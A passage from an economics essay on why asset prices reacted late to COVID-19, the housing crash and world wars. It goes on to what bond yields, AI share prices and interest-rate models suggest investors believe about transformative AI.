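By the standard Mamaysky used, chance alone would produce about nine pairs in each of the first two rows. So news contained information about the next day's prices before mid-March, but hardly any afterwards. Reported case numbers had little effect on any market except ten-year bonds.

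Still, the second row contains more pairs than the first, so markets predicted the news more often than the news predicted markets. This is the reverse influence Shiller warned about. Mamaysky thinks alarming articles led to selling, which led to more alarming articles. The early period also has only about 40 trading days, most of the movement came after 24 February, and forced selling could have caused some of the reversals. The study gives good reason to think that stories made the crash more violent, but it doesn't show that the absence of a story kept prices high in early February.

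Evidence on housing is thinner. Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry measured the stories companies told about their business and found that companies expanded after adopting an optimistic one, even though the optimism did not predict better results. Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024) quotes their estimate that such stories explain 18 percent of the fall in output in the recession after the housing crash, but this estimate does not cover prices. A contagious belief in rising house prices would fit what Foote and colleagues describe, but they point out that economists have no robust theory of when such optimism breaks out. The epidemic model doesn't provide one either, because nobody knows how contagious a story is until it has spread.

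### Waiting for better evidence

Investors may also have been slow to reprice because they had little information. Mamaysky points out in *Financial markets and news about the coronavirus* that there were no hard data on the pandemic's economic effects in February and March 2020. If the lack of information explains the delay, prices should move promptly when informative news arrives, and their subsequent moves should be unpredictable.

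The timing often fits this explanation. Investors sold on the first trading day after Italy's lockdown and within days of Austria's ultimatum in 1914. But while a lack of data justifies delaying a decision that is expensive to undo, such as closing a factory, it doesn't justify leaving a price unchanged, because an investor can pay a little less today and more tomorrow if the news improves.

Investors might reasonably have held on if they thought they could sell quickly. Guttentag and Herring list this belief among the conditions that encourage disaster myopia, because people who expect to sell in time see no need to study the danger. Selling in time works for one investor but not when everyone tries it at once, as they did in July 1914, when the exchanges closed within a week or so.

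Waiting for evidence also cannot explain mispricing that persisted after the evidence had arrived. VIX futures were still too cheap in March 2020, when the danger was obvious, and a simple trading rule made money from the mispricing.

### Counting on a rescue

Investors can reasonably charge little for risk if somebody else will bear the loss. Ignoring interest, a bond with a 5 percent chance of paying nothing instead of $100 should cost $95. If investors expect the government to cover 80 percent of any loss, it should cost $99. A historian who overlooks the guarantee will think investors ignored the danger. Guttentag and Herring note that expected government help can lead banks to take too much risk even when they judge the odds correctly.

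Some years before the crisis, Haldane heard officials at a seminar on stress tests ask why banks tested themselves against such mild slumps. The other bankers looked at their shoes when one of them replied that staff had no incentive to run severe tests. In a severe slump, the banker said, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the bank anyway.

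This is only one anecdote, but it separates two reasons for running mild tests that look the same from outside. A bank may believe a severe slump is nearly impossible, or it may expect someone else to bear the losses.

Government rescues usually protect a bank's lenders more than its shareholders, so expecting a rescue could justify a low interest rate on bank debt but not a high price for bank shares. By February 2009 bank shares had lost almost 60 percent of their value. The managers of mortgage securities who bought second homes between 2004 and 2006 could not have counted on the government to cover their losses either. The expectation of a rescue probably made banks more careless, but it is a poor explanation for the optimism of their shareholders and staff.

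Shareholders did not fully count on official support in 2020. If they had, the S&P 500 would hardly have lost a third of its value, or jumped almost 10 percent in a day as the support took shape. In *Financial Markets and News About the Coronavirus*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Mamaysky speculates that strong action by central banks ended the market's overreaction to news in mid-March. The timing roughly fits, since the Federal Reserve made emergency announcements on 15 and 22 March. But the Dow Jones index had its second-worst day ever on 16 March, so the first announcement did not reassure investors immediately.

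### Why sceptics didn't correct the price

A few investors who know better can profit by betting against the majority and move the price, but only when such bets aren't too expensive or risky. The Bear Stearns fund discovered the risk when subprime tranches rebounded in the spring of 2007. Before 2006, investors who disagreed with the market had no index of subprime insurance to trade.

If limits on betting against prices were the main cause of late repricing, prices should have been most wrong where such bets were hardest to make. That fits housing much better than COVID-19. Anyone could sell S&P 500 futures in February 2020 at almost no cost, and the buyer of a VIX future in March could not lose more than its price. These limits also can't explain why the majority was too calm. The mortgage managers could have protected themselves without betting against anything if they had just stopped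 buying houses.

The same limits can keep prices too low after they have fallen, as probably happened when few investors had the cash to buy AAA tranches.

### The cases and explanations compared

The marks below are judgments, and a dash means that the evidence doesn't bear on the explanation. The 1918 influenza pandemic is left out because investors' calm turned out to be about right. Neglected risk fits the most episodes, partly because it predicts both the calm and the panic, but also because it leaves so much freedom in choosing what investors neglected. Reasonable waiting explains the timing of many falls but not their size. A combination therefore seems more likely than any single cause, with investors failing to imagine a particular consequence and then finding too few buyers once they did.

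| Evidence | Disaster myopia | Neglected risk | Narratives | Reasonable waiting | Expected rescue | Limits on betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent** | | | | | | |
| COVID-19: shares fell first in countries that had SARS | Fit | Fit | Fit | Misfit | – | – |
| Housing: analysts gave a crash a 5 percent chance in 2005 | Misfit | Misfit | – | Fit | – | – |
| 1914: no general war for 99 years | Fit | Fit | – | Fit | – | – |
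| 1939: Belgian bonds moved little despite the invasion of 1914 | Misfit | Misfit | – | – | – | – |
| **Length of lag** | | | | | | |
| COVID-19: a month of calm, then heavy selling the day after Italy's lockdown | – | Fit | Fit | Fit | – | Misfit |
| Housing: cost of AAA insurance rose eightfold in six months | – | Fit | – | Misfit | – | – |
| 1914: almost four weeks of calm, then panic within days | – | Fit | Fit | Fit | – | – |
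| 1930s: bonds in Zurich fell in steps over several years | – | Misfit | – | Fit | – | – |
| **Which market moved first** | | | | | | |
| COVID-19: copper, oil and bond yields fell before shares | – | – | Misfit | Fit | – | – |
| Housing: low-rated tranches fell early, but insiders had kept buying homes | Fit | Fit | – | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit |
| 1914: Austrian bonds fell a week before the ultimatum was public | – | – | Misfit | – | – | – |
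| 1930s: German bonds fell as soon as Hitler took office | – | – | – | Fit | – | – |
| **Overshooting** | | | | | | |
| COVID-19: dividend futures for 2021 fell to little over half the eventual payout | – | Fit | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Fit |
| Housing: AAA prices implied losses of 49 percent on the loans | – | Fit | – | Misfit | Misfit | Fit |
| 1914: bonds were still too expensive after five months of war | – | Misfit | – | – | – | – |

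## How markets have responded to news about AI

Unlike the pandemics, wars and housing crash, AI is still unfolding, so nobody can yet say whether investors have been too calm or too excited about it. But we can already check which of its risks have moved prices since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and how long those moves took.

### Chips, software and data centres

On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that had built a model close to the best American ones on what looked like a small budget. If others could do the same, AI companies might need fewer chips. DeepSeek had released the model, R1, a week earlier. In late December it had reported that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million.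 Prices therefore took a week or a month to react, depending on whether the first real evidence was R1's release or the December cost report.

A year later, in early 2026, the value of software companies plummeted because investors feared that AI would destroy their business model, as Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) recounts. By September investors were instead worried mainly about overvalued shares, too much money in a few companies and circular financing.

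That worry turned into a sell-off in the autumn. American shares reached a record in October and then mostly fell because investors feared a bubble in AI shares, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, jumped 6.5 percent on 23 November (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026)), when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had resigned over a scandal earlier that month. The S&P 500 still finished November about 2.6 percent lower (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026)). The deeper concerns, according to Associated Press, were whether data centres would ever earn back their cost, how companies would pay for them at high interest rates, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would bring more regulation.

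All of these are familiar business risks. Chipmakers have lost sales before when customers found cheaper alternatives, and new technology has ruined established companies many times. Investors overpaid for railways in the nineteenth century and for internet companies in the 1990s. The fall in software shares comes closest to something new, since a machine that can replace one kind of skilled work might replace many others, but investors feared for the profits of just one industry.

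These episodes show that investors can reprice AI companies within days or weeks when they have precedents. They are poor evidence of how quickly investors would respond to an unprecedented danger. In February 2020, investors had likewise sold shares in companies that traded with China, but the S&P 500 still rose to a record.

### Bond yields around new models

Shares in an AI company can rise because investors expect the company to make money, even if they think AI will change little else. Government bonds have no such direct link to AI, so if their prices move when AI news arrives, investors may be changing their expectations for the whole economy.

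Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) uses bonds to look for signs that investors expect transformative AI. The paper defines this as AI that has a large and lasting effect on living standards, either by raising growth or by putting human survival at risk. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

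Yields on US government bonds fell around these release dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. For a bond that pays $100 in 20 years, a 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price by about 2 percent. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which may be explained by laboratories letting some outside experts try new models early.

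Releases often came so close together that several could affect yields on the same day. Andrews and Farboodi therefore described each day's change as

change in yield = sum of αⱼ over all nearby releases + random error,

where j is the number of trading days before or after a release. Adding up the α's from 15 days before to 15 days after gives the total effect of a typical release.

Yields move for many reasons, so the fall could have been luck. The two economists checked this in two main ways:

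- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced an effect as extreme.
- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but slid the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another. It also requires data from long after each release, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

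They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed around each one on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier, which suggests faster progress than people had expected. For the other 13, it moved later. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

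| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Faster progress | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Slower progress | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is strongest for the "faster" releases in the shorter window. In that window, yields also tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved forward more. The result does not depend on any single release, but it can lose statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of dates are left out. For the "faster" releases, the fall in long-maturity yields was also unusual compared with moves around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and government bond auctions.

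A bigger problem is that the release dates are close together. Sixteen of the 30 fall in 2025, and hardly any trading day that year was more than three weeks from a release, so there were few ordinary days for comparison. Other AI news also fell inside the windows. For example, Google and OpenAI released models on 30 and 31 January 2025, just after the DeepSeek sell-off.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors as a group take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the same dates. That doesn't refute their conclusion, because good news about profits and a change in discount rates can cancel out in a share price. But whether the fall in yields is evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously depends on why yields fell.

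### Why yields might fall when AI improves

The direction of the move is puzzling, because in standard theory faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both give people less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates. If the theory is right, investors responded to each new AI model by expecting slower growth or by lowering the odds of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

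Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. They call these figures surprisingly large. The second is very hard to believe, because it would require investors to have started in 2022 with at least a 2.9 percent yearly chance of extinction or boundless wealth, and then to have mostly stopped believing in it as the models got better.

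Bond prices also show that changes in the perceived odds of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the market's response to AI releases. If humanity died out before 2045, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one maturing that year would both be worthless, so a lower chance of extinction should raise both prices by the same percentage. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than long-term protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

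Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors welcome AI progress. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, who save much of any extra money, and their savings push interest rates down. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches shareholders, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little or see their wages lose value. These savers expect to be poorer, so they save more, even though the economy is growing faster.

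Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue instead that AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises, but most government spending doesn't. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that when slower growth reduces U.S. federal revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 70 basis points.

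On those figures, a fall of 10 basis points requires investors to expect only about 0.014 points of extra growth a year. That is much easier to believe than the simple model's figures, but far from transformative. If Kung and colleagues are right, bond investors expect AI to be only somewhat useful.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of safer debt in the price of insurance against an American government default, and found no consistent change around the releases. This tests only part of the argument by Kung and colleagues, who expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds. Default insurance covers neither. A more serious problem for their argument is that short-term inflation expectations fell around the "slower" releases but not the "faster" ones, the opposite of what it implies.

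*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates all of these explanations. Nearly all the models in the original research were closed, meaning only the company that built them can run or modify them freely. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open models. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points for the median closed model and rose by roughly 10 for the median open one. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

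Open models tend to be less capable, but Björkegren found no meaningful link between yields and a model's performance or how far it trailed the best available model. If AI progress lowered yields by making the government richer, open models should have lowered them too. The difference between open and closed models fits better with explanations based on who receives the gains, since closed models concentrate profits in a few companies and open ones spread the gains more widely. Businesses may also borrow more to build their own systems around open models, which would push rates up.

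However, the rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests Björkegren could not clearly separate it from the general trend. Björkegren also found that changes in the Metaculus forecast made no meaningful difference, whereas Andrews and Farboodi, using a later and different set of releases, found that they mattered a great deal. With a few dozen overlapping events, two careful studies can easily disagree on this. The bond evidence gives some reason to think that investors respond to new models, but it doesn't yet show what they believe about them.

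### What investors say about extinction

In September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors whether this concerned them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No", saying that the end of civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. The danger could even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

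Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the broker Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures than about human extinction. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Some investors did worry that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, which would dilute their holdings.

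These are the views of a few people, but investors' behaviour at Anthropic's stock market listing was consistent with them. The company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still valued it at more than $1.3 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

The investors had heard the warnings, so this was not strictly a neglected risk. Some may think extinction very unlikely, while others may think it likely enough to matter but see no point in pricing it, since no investment would pay off afterwards. Investors during the Cuban Missile Crisis had the same reason to hold on to their shares. Malek's answer also resembles the reasoning of February 2020, when investors looked for the most familiar part of a new threat.

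### The report of 24 November 2026

A warning that AI laboratories might have to hold back their products should be easier for investors to price than a warning of extinction, because it affects revenue. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

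It appeared at 5:45 a.m. in New York, almost four hours before the stock market opened. Less than an hour and a half later, Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 IPO price. They fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), 5 or 6 percent below the previous close.

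Apart from its timing, little about Anthropic's fall suggests a reaction to the report. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell too, by 5.9 percent, and the data centre company CoreWeave by nearly 12 percent. It attributes the fall in technology shares to the expectation of new tariffs and to Nvidia losing part of the previous day's 31 percent gain. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) describes the cause of Anthropic's fall as "not immediately clear". Most American shares rose that day, helped by good news about consumer confidence.

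The report was not followed by a lasting slide like the one that began after Italy's lockdown. AI shares fell steeply again the next morning, then recovered most of the loss by the close (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026)). On 30 November Anthropic's shares jumped 15.9 percent, according to Xinhua. One could still argue that the report hit the whole AI industry at once because, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) pointed out, chipmakers and data centres also depend on new models going on sale. The article added, though, that investors had so far paid little attention to safety concerns.

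Investors may have learned little from the report, since Anthropic's own head of alignment research had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. A sensible reaction might also have been too small to notice. At a discount rate of 10 percent, delaying all of a company's profits by a year lowers its share price by about 9 percent. A 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of such a delay would therefore lower the price by less than 2 percent, and Anthropic's shares moved much more than that within the day.

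## What quiet prices say about transformative AI

One company's share price moves too much from day to day to show whether investors expect AI to multiply economic growth or to kill everyone. Long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for expected inflation, may be a better gauge because standard theory implies that either expectation should raise them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, and last updated their paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, in June 2026. Because real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

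### Why either outcome should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be far richer next year has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer them more. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + m + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The multiplier σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With impatience of 1 percent, no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent and σ equal to 1, the real rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the rate becomes 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but the yearly chance of extinction is 5 percent, the rate is 8 percent.

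Those numbers are extreme because Chow and colleagues define transformative AI more narrowly than Andrews and Farboodi do, as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Nobody knows when it might arrive, so they calculated the 30-year real rate for different odds of its arrival. In their model, growth is 1.8 percent until the technology arrives. There is then an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and a 15 percent chance that everyone dies.

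| Investors' odds of transformative AI, as of early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The mix of growth and extinction hardly changes the rate. With the odds in the third row, it is 5.8 percent if the technology is certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if it is certain to be fatal.

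At the end of 2022 the 30-year American real yield was 1.6 percent, and no real yield in the data had exceeded 5 percent. If the model is roughly right, investors can't have given transformative AI an even chance of arriving within five or ten years. The evidence against the first two rows is much weaker, because yields often move by half a point or a point for other reasons. They could have looked normal even if investors had given the technology a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2043.

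By 31 March 2026 the yield had risen to 2.75 percent, which Halperin noted was the highest in 20 or 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The increase since 2022 almost exactly matches the prediction in the second row, but it probably has little to do with AI. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation is the likelier cause. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimated the real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead and measured how it changed in the three-day windows around major model releases. Over the first half of the decade, these changes added up to a fall of 23 to 35 basis points, although the rate itself rose. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained. The method would also miss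 any gradual change in investors' views of AI between releases.

### How reliable is the link?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that higher yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next decade or two. The periods overlap and the oldest data start in 1985, so there are only a few independent observations. They found a similar relationship when they added inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research, mostly on shorter-term rates, that found a modest or even negative relationship. No country in any of these data grew at close to 30 percent a year for a decade.

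There are no data on extinction either, but researchers have studied people who learn how long they are likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there expected to live longer, so they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction should discourage saving even more, because no children would be left to inherit the money.

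The effect of growth on interest rates is less certain, especially if the gains are unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper's abstract describing a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it consists largely of new products, such as treatments for ageing, people may want to save to afford them.

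Chow and colleagues answer the point about inequality by arguing that asset prices depend mostly on the wealthy. If an elite expects to become very rich, its members will save less, which should push rates up even if everyone else saves as before. Chow and colleagues also doubt that an economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone. This is a fair answer for growth of 30 percent but less so for 5 or 10 percent. Halperin himself says that even 5 percent growth, which would be very fast by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, while Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will allow lower rates.

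Some investors may not expect a boom. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares today with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year instead of 1.7. Klein argues that, judging by that boom, real rates are now lower than they would be if another were coming.

### AI shares as insurance

Shares in AI companies have been anything but quiet, so it is tempting to look there instead. But shares are a poor gauge of expected growth, because growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. The price of a share whose dividends grow steadily is next year's dividend divided by r − g. Putting the Ramsey rule into this, without extinction risk, gives

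r − g = δ + (σ − 1)g.

If σ is 1, growth has no effect on the ratio of price to dividends. If σ is 2 and impatience is 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 3 percent lowers this ratio by a quarter. A higher chance of extinction also lowers it.

High share prices can even be a sign of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. Suppose a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it. The household then consumes 25 percent less than before and, at the level of risk aversion Chen assumes, values an extra dollar about three times as much. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20 percent. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, but they can't cover the whole loss because much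 of the gain goes to founders and private owners whose shares the public can't buy.

If the yearly chance of such an event is 0.1 percent, AI shares trade at 10.4 times their dividends and other shares at 9.8 times. If the chance is 1 percent, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. Adding a 20 percent risk that the event kills everyone lowers the latter figures to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares can't insure investors against an event that kills them.

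The same fear should make safe bonds more attractive. With Chen's numbers and no extinction risk, a 1 percent yearly chance of displacement lowers the one-year safe interest rate by more than 2 percentage points. Investors who take transformative AI very seriously and expect to lose from it could therefore explain both expensive AI shares and steady bond yields.

Chen shows that this is possible but offers little evidence that it is happening. The Nasdaq has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits both the model and ordinary optimism about technology profits. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen warns in the preface that a later result, on when households would want to block AI, is wrong as stated, but the share prices above don't depend on it.

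### The objection from COVID-19

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the original essay appeared, argued that investors' calm about AI means little if they reacted late to COVID-19, a familiar kind of threat whose damage was only weeks away. Defenders of the market reply that 21 February was the first day at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors sold almost as soon as they knew the virus was spreading. That explains the timing of the sales, but not why the record price of 19 February reflected so little risk of a pandemic.

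Chow and colleagues regard the current price as almost certainly wrong but still the best available guess. They ask how fast prices reflect new information, and think that for most things the answer is "pretty fast". They cite the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after which investors apparently identified the company responsible before officials had published any finding. They also cite the 461 percent rise in lithium producers' shares in 1954, after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public, although the government had not revealed that the bomb used lithium.

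These examples are less helpful for AI, because a few engineers could work out which company or metal was involved and trade the right shares, while nobody can work out the growth rate of the 2040s that way. The examples are also hand-picked successes.

Halperin has since given a more cautious account of how information spreads among investors. In September 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he said that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, and that the idea was still spreading. The average ten-year growth forecast from investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed, though some individual forecasters had become much more optimistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early believer, had started a hedge fund that reportedly managed $1.5 billion and had earned 47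 percent. He cited the interest-rate argument and expected rates to rise once bond traders caught on. Halperin warned against reading too much into such successes, because people rarely publicize their losing bets.

Investors who expect transformative AI can't move yields much if they hold little of the wealth. On *Justified Posteriors*, Basil Halperin describes asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth and perhaps by their tolerance for risk. Suppose investors with 1 percent of wealth are certain of 30 percent growth and the rest expect 2 percent. The weighted average is 2.28 percent, so with σ equal to 1 the real rate rises by only 0.28 percentage points. Yields could therefore look normal even if the best-informed investors were certain that growth would surge.

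An episode in February 2026 suggests that investors do react to arguments about the distant future. An essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers until nobody had money to spend. It went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin doubted the essay's economics but took the reaction as a sign of how far ahead markets look. The reaction is at least as good an example of a story spreading from person to person. Selling because of the essay would show that investors were paying attention, but not that they were good at forecasting.

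### How far the analogy holds

Markets probably have more trouble pricing AI than they had pricing COVID-19, because the horizon is longer. An investor who bet on a crash in early February 2020 had to wait a few weeks, while a bet on 30-year yields could take many years to pay off. Halperin compares the problem to prediction markets four years before an American presidential election, where candidates with no chance keep odds that are far too high. Betting against them would make money eventually, but few people want to tie up their cash for four years. A long bet can also gain or lose for unrelated reasons. Someone who bet against 30-year inflation-protected bonds at the end of 2022 because they expected transformative AI would have seen the price fall by roughly a fifth by March 2026, but probably because of inflation and central banks.

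On the other hand, investors get far more feedback on AI than they did on COVID. In February 2020, they had case counts but, before Italy, no example of a rich country shutting down. With AI, they see new models every few weeks and company revenues every quarter, so they can repeatedly check whether progress is faster than they expected. This should make them less likely to miss an economic boom, though mortgage investors had years of monthly data on house prices and defaults and still misjudged the risk. Feedback also helps little in judging extinction risk, because avoiding catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, as it was in the Cold War.

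Investors may also gain less from being right about AI than from being right about COVID-19. People who bought VIX futures on 2 March 2020 had their profit by 18 March and could spend it as usual. If AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, average consumption is almost 14 times higher after a decade, and an extra dollar matters much less. Traders have the least incentive to price extinction, because a bet on rising rates pays off only if other investors become frightened before everyone dies. Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing avoids this problem. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 without interest expects to repay only $5. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and anyone who spends the money and survives still owes it.

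Investors in 2020 could also trade many contracts closely tied to the danger, including VIX futures, dividend futures and options on particular industries. Investors today can bet on AI through chipmakers, data centres and software companies, but these are bets on profits. Halperin told Justified Posteriors that he had found no long-term prediction market on advanced AI with real money at stake. The closest was a contract on whether, by 2030, a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human. Metaculus collects forecasts, but its users don't lose money when they are wrong. In this respect AI resembles American housing before the ABX index was launched.

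The last difference depends on how AI develops. If growth climbs from 3 percent to 5 and then 10, investors will have time to adjust, much as bond prices in Zurich fell in steps during the 1930s. If a system suddenly escapes human control, investors may have less warning than they did in July 1914. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts of Justified Posteriors, thinks yields would be a late signal even if progress were gradual, because spending on data centres would reach 5 or 10 percent of national income before most investors expected 30 percent growth. Halperin replies that expectations can change before anyone builds anything. In principle they can, but in most of the cases from 1914 to 2020, the heaviest selling came only after investors had seen the danger arrive somewhere.

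So markets should price AI better than they priced COVID-19 if AI transforms the economy gradually and its owners can enjoy their profits, but worse if the danger is sudden extinction.

### Putting a number on the inference

How much should quiet yields change somebody's estimate? Suppose a person gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Call yields quiet if the 30-year real rate stays below 5 percent. If no transformation is near, yields should be quiet 95 percent of the time, allowing for an occasional rise caused by inflation or government debt. The remaining number is the miss rate, the chance that yields stay quiet even though a transformation really is near. Bayes' rule then gives

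new estimate = (0.20 × miss rate) ÷ (0.20 × miss rate + 0.80 × 0.95).

| Miss rate | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 20% |

If markets would miss a real transformation 60 percent of the time, quiet yields lower a 20 percent estimate of its probability only to about 14 percent. If they would miss it 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls below 3 percent. At a miss rate of 95 percent, yields are equally likely to be quiet whether or not a transformation is coming, so the estimate stays at 20 percent.

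Yields may not rise before a transformation even if investors are reasonable. The public evidence may not yet justify high odds, or investors may expect a transformation without yields rising, as in the models where the gains go to a minority. Suppose a transformation is coming, with a 50 percent chance that investors expect it and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that yields rise clearly. The chance of a visible signal is then 40 percent, so the miss rate is 60 percent.

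The four historical cases offer a rough check. Prices were calm until shortly before the shock in the cases of COVID-19, American housing and the First World War. Before the Second World War, investors in London and Zurich had partly priced in the danger, although Nordic investors had not. If that case counts as a success, markets missed three of the four shocks. Adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary success, as with house prices, gives a miss rate of 67 percent.

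This is very weak evidence. The four events are famous partly because they surprised people, which makes the miss rate look too high. The influenza of 1918 doesn't count as a miss, because business recovered quickly, and the false alarms are relevant to the 95 percent figure rather than the miss rate. But the count also makes the miss rate look too low in one way, because it treats any price move before the disaster as a success, while the estimate for AI requires prices to move years ahead. Of the four events, only the Second World War comes close to meeting that requirement.

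A miss rate above half therefore seems more reasonable than 10 percent, at least until AI has visibly changed economy-wide growth. The rate should be higher for extinction than for growth. Halperin declines to turn yields into exact probabilities and uses them as a check on the shortest forecasts, which is about as much as they can support. Even the modest fall from 20 to 14 percent assumes that the person hadn't already taken other investors' scepticism into account. Someone who settled on 20 percent partly because markets were calm should hardly lower it again for the same reason.
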